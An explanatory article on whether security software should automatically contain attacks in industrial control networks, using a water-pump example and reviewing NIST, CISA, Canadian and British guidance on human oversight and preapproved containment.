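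Stouffer and colleagues also recommend testing every sensor away from the plant, then running it in a test or learning mode on real traffic to reduce false positives. They tell organizations to consider whether a sensor fails open.

Sensors typically sit between the control network and the company's office network. Automatic blocking is easier to justify at this boundary than inside the plant, because the controllers can still communicate with one another and with the control room. But some plants depend on business applications in the office network, and according to the guide, an incident there can lead to the plant being disconnected or shut down.

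The guide is also cautious about antivirus software, which earlier NIST tests found could interfere with time-critical control. It recommends updating signatures when the system is not critical to operations, and deciding which control files the software should skip during production. Ordinary Windows, Unix and Linux machines in the plant, such as engineering workstations and backup servers, can receive automatic updates much as office computers do. The caution therefore applies most to the controllers and the computers that run the process directly.

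The guide does recognize that containing an attack may require shutting down a process or cutting communications, and says responders should understand and communicate the effects. For remote sites without permanent staff, it suggests designers may need to provide a remote shutdown or disconnect to limit the damage until someone arrives. It does not propose that software decide when to use such a switch, though software could operate one as easily as a person could.

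### A pump controller isolated by mistake

Suppose a town's water tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and contains 800. A pump several kilometres away delivers 300 cubic metres an hour, and the town uses 100. The tank sends its level to the pump's controller over the network.

An engineer at the utility's office connects a new laptop and begins loading a revised program onto the controller. The security software has no record of this laptop, and attackers also reprogram controllers, so it isolates the controller. This cuts the controller off from the tank's readings, the control room and the engineer, who can no longer correct the problem remotely.

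The outcome depends on how the controller responds to losing contact. If it keeps the pump running, the tank gains 200 cubic metres an hour and is full after one hour. If the engineer needs 90 minutes to reach the pump, about 100 cubic metres overflow. If the controller stops the pump, the tank can supply the town for eight hours. Stopping seems safer at normal demand, but the water would last only two hours if firefighters raised demand to 400 cubic metres an hour. Stopping a pump that removes sewage or cools a furnace could be more dangerous than leaving it running.

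Several safeguards would limit the harm:

| Safeguard | Effect in this case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The software only raises alerts during announced maintenance | The controller stays connected | An attacker may strike during the same period |
| The software blocks the laptop, not the controller | The engineer loses her connection, but the tank and control room keep theirs | It can't undo a program already loaded |
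| The isolation ends after ten minutes | The tank gains about 33 cubic metres at most | A real attacker can wait ten minutes |
| A mechanical valve closes when the tank is full, and a pressure switch stops the pump | The tank doesn't overflow, even without a network | The operators still can't see the level |
| The screen marks old readings as out of date | The operators know to send someone | It doesn't restore control |

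Blocking the laptop is probably the best automatic response. It interrupts the suspicious activity almost as well as isolating the controller, and a mistake delays an engineer instead of endangering the water supply. The mechanical valve and the pressure switch are valuable because they work even if the security software misses a real attack.

### Human oversight and fail-safe design

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. The advice mostly concerns AI that helps run an industrial plant, for example by predicting when a generator will fail. Much of it is also relevant to security software that isolates a controller, because isolating a controller changes how the plant runs.

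The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The concern about delay is a reason to leave time-critical control to conventional automation rather than to add a person, since that would not make a slow AI system faster.

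CISA and its partners recommend fail-safe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds for making that switch, and plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. They should also keep up their manual skills, because they can fall back on manual operation only if someone still knows how to do it.

These measures mainly help when an AI system stops or performs visibly badly. A security program that wrongly isolates one pump controller may be working normally otherwise, so its mistake might not cross any threshold. The agencies address this problem more directly by asking operators to compare the expected false positives with the base rate of true positives. In Axelsson's example, the same comparison showed that most alarms were false.

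Two technical recommendations also affect automatic response. The first is to log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Such a log could help keep analysts from mistaking an automatic response for an attack, as Defender's users did in 2025. The second is to send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access back into it. An AI system outside the network could then raise an alarm, but it could isolate a controller only if the operator provided a separate path for commands.

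This guidance gives little sign that operators now let software contain attacks inside their control networks. Its examples for a company's business networks include "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" (IT here means ordinary office computing), but the list mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no adoption figures. Companies that sell automatic response, including Darktrace, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the document, so its caution doesn't come only from officials unfamiliar with the products.

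### CISA's alert of November 2026

Recent attacks have made this caution harder to maintain. In September 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet. The campaign affected manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities, according to the centre's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026).

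On November 30, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported that the agency had responded to numerous US incidents involving software in which language-model agents carry out stages of an attack. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. CISA does not say how many incidents there were or whether any of them reached a control network.

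According to the alert, the frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. Most of the advice is therefore about prevention. Organizations should take systems off the internet where possible, install security updates promptly, restrict permissions and divide their networks. Removing a waterworks' pump controller from the internet, for example, prevents many attacks without the need to judge traffic during an attack. CISA also recommends watching for bursts of activity and disabled security tools.

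The advice on containment is a single sentence recommending that organizations designate authorized users to perform "preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident".

### How approval in advance works

When an organization approves actions in advance, it decides before an attack which actions are acceptable and who may take them. During the attack, the designated person decides only whether the situation calls for one of those actions. Approving each action individually combines these two decisions.

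| Arrangement | Settled before the attack | Decided during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Who has the authority to approve | Whether this action is acceptable and whether the situation calls for it |
| Approval in advance, as in CISA's alert | The acceptable actions and the people who may take them | A designated person judges whether the situation calls for one |
| Preset automatic response, such as a Snort rule | The action and its exact trigger | Nothing; the software acts when the trigger occurs |
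| Choice left to software | At most, a list of permitted actions and limits | The software judges the situation and selects the action |

The alert does not call for autonomous response, because its authorized users are people who judge each case. A company could give software the same advance approval, but it would also have to approve the trigger, which is harder to get right.

Suppose an analyst at the waterworks needs five minutes to assess an alert and another 40 to reach the manager who can authorize a disconnection. If the manager approves disconnections in advance, the delay falls from 45 minutes to five. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) reports that a group called Storm-0940 in some cases went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to cloud systems in less than three hours. Saving 40 minutes could decide the outcome of such an attack,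 but it would make no difference against an intruder who spreads within seconds.

Testing a containment action is as important as preapproving it. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes a person at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 am and has to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water. A test could answer that question in advance. In the pump example, it would show that isolating the controller also cuts off the tank's readings. The result can go out of date, though, if an engineer later connects another system through the same link.

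Approval in advance also fails if the designated person is asleep. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or a water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight, and he wants the government to help fund shared monitoring around the clock. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security wants public money for defensive automation and practical standards for automated containment. Both men work for security vendors. For a water utility, shared monitoring seems the safer first step because a person can phone the plant before disconnecting anything, although it would still be too slow for the fastest attacks.

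### The Canadian and British advice

CISA's alert links to the Canadian advisory, which refers readers to the October bulletin for protective measures. The bulletin comes closest to CISA's position. In it, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organizations to decide in advance who can isolate an account, application, network or service, and to practice for incidents that unfold within hours. The Centre warns that decisions that once allowed time for discussion may soon have to be made in minutes, but it doesn't conclude that software should make them.

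Both Canadian documents state that attacks are not yet fully autonomous, since people still choose the targets and oversee the operation. But the tools are easy to obtain. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found that ARTEX, the framework Storm-0940 used, accounted for about 46% of the infrastructure for such tools it identified worldwide. People copied ARTEX more than 12,000 times before its developer closed the source code on October 8.

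The British document that CISA cites, the NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, puts more weight on prevention, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC says that good basic security can prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the frameworks are noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now. If so, many organizations have time to respond without giving software more authority.

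The NCSC had addressed autonomy more directly in August, in interim guidance on AI agents of all kinds. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the guidance separates agents with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. It says an organization should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then apply stronger controls the more freely it acts, without relying on the safety features built into the model. CISA's approval in advance concerns the authority of people, which is a different question, but the two approaches can be combined. A waterworks could let an agent investigate alerts and recommend an action from the approved list, and leave any disconnection to a designated operator.

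### Which texts bind anyone

Almost all of these texts are advice.

| Text | Legal force | What it says about disruption |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guide, 2023 | Guideline for federal agencies; voluntary for other organizations | Responders should understand and communicate the effects of shutdowns and disconnections |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT, 2025 | None; it states that all actions under it are voluntary | AI systems should fail without disrupting critical operations |
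| CISA alert, 2026 | None; CISA provides it for information | Containment actions should be tested |
| Canadian bulletin, 2026 | Advice | Organizations should decide who can isolate what |

The alert does point to one binding text, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, but it covers the order in which federal civilian agencies install security updates, not containment. The NCSC's August guidance is also advice, and the agency intends to replace it with a formal version.

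The containment advice in the American and Canadian texts sets no limit on collateral disruption, such as a maximum number of customers who may lose service or a maximum time to restore it. The joint guidance comes closest in a fictional example about generator maintenance, which requires erroneous alarms to be "rare" but gives no rate. The joint guidance explicitly leaves operators' existing legal obligations in place, so a utility that cut off a town's water by mistake could not use the guidance as an excuse.

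Governments also accept considerable disruption when people choose it. On the day of CISA's alert, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) announced that the Canadian government might temporarily take some public web pages and services offline while it installed security updates. This could inconvenience more people than isolating a laptop would, but officials, unlike software reacting to an attack, can warn the public and choose the time.

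A useful limit on automatic containment in a plant would be based on the service the plant provides instead of the number of devices affected. A cap of five isolated machines an hour would permit the mistake in the pump example, which involved only one. A rule that no automatic action may interrupt the readings between the tank and the pump for more than ten minutes would have kept the tank from overflowing. To write such a rule, the utility would have to know which connections its water supply depends on. It needs the same knowledge to test a containment action in advance.
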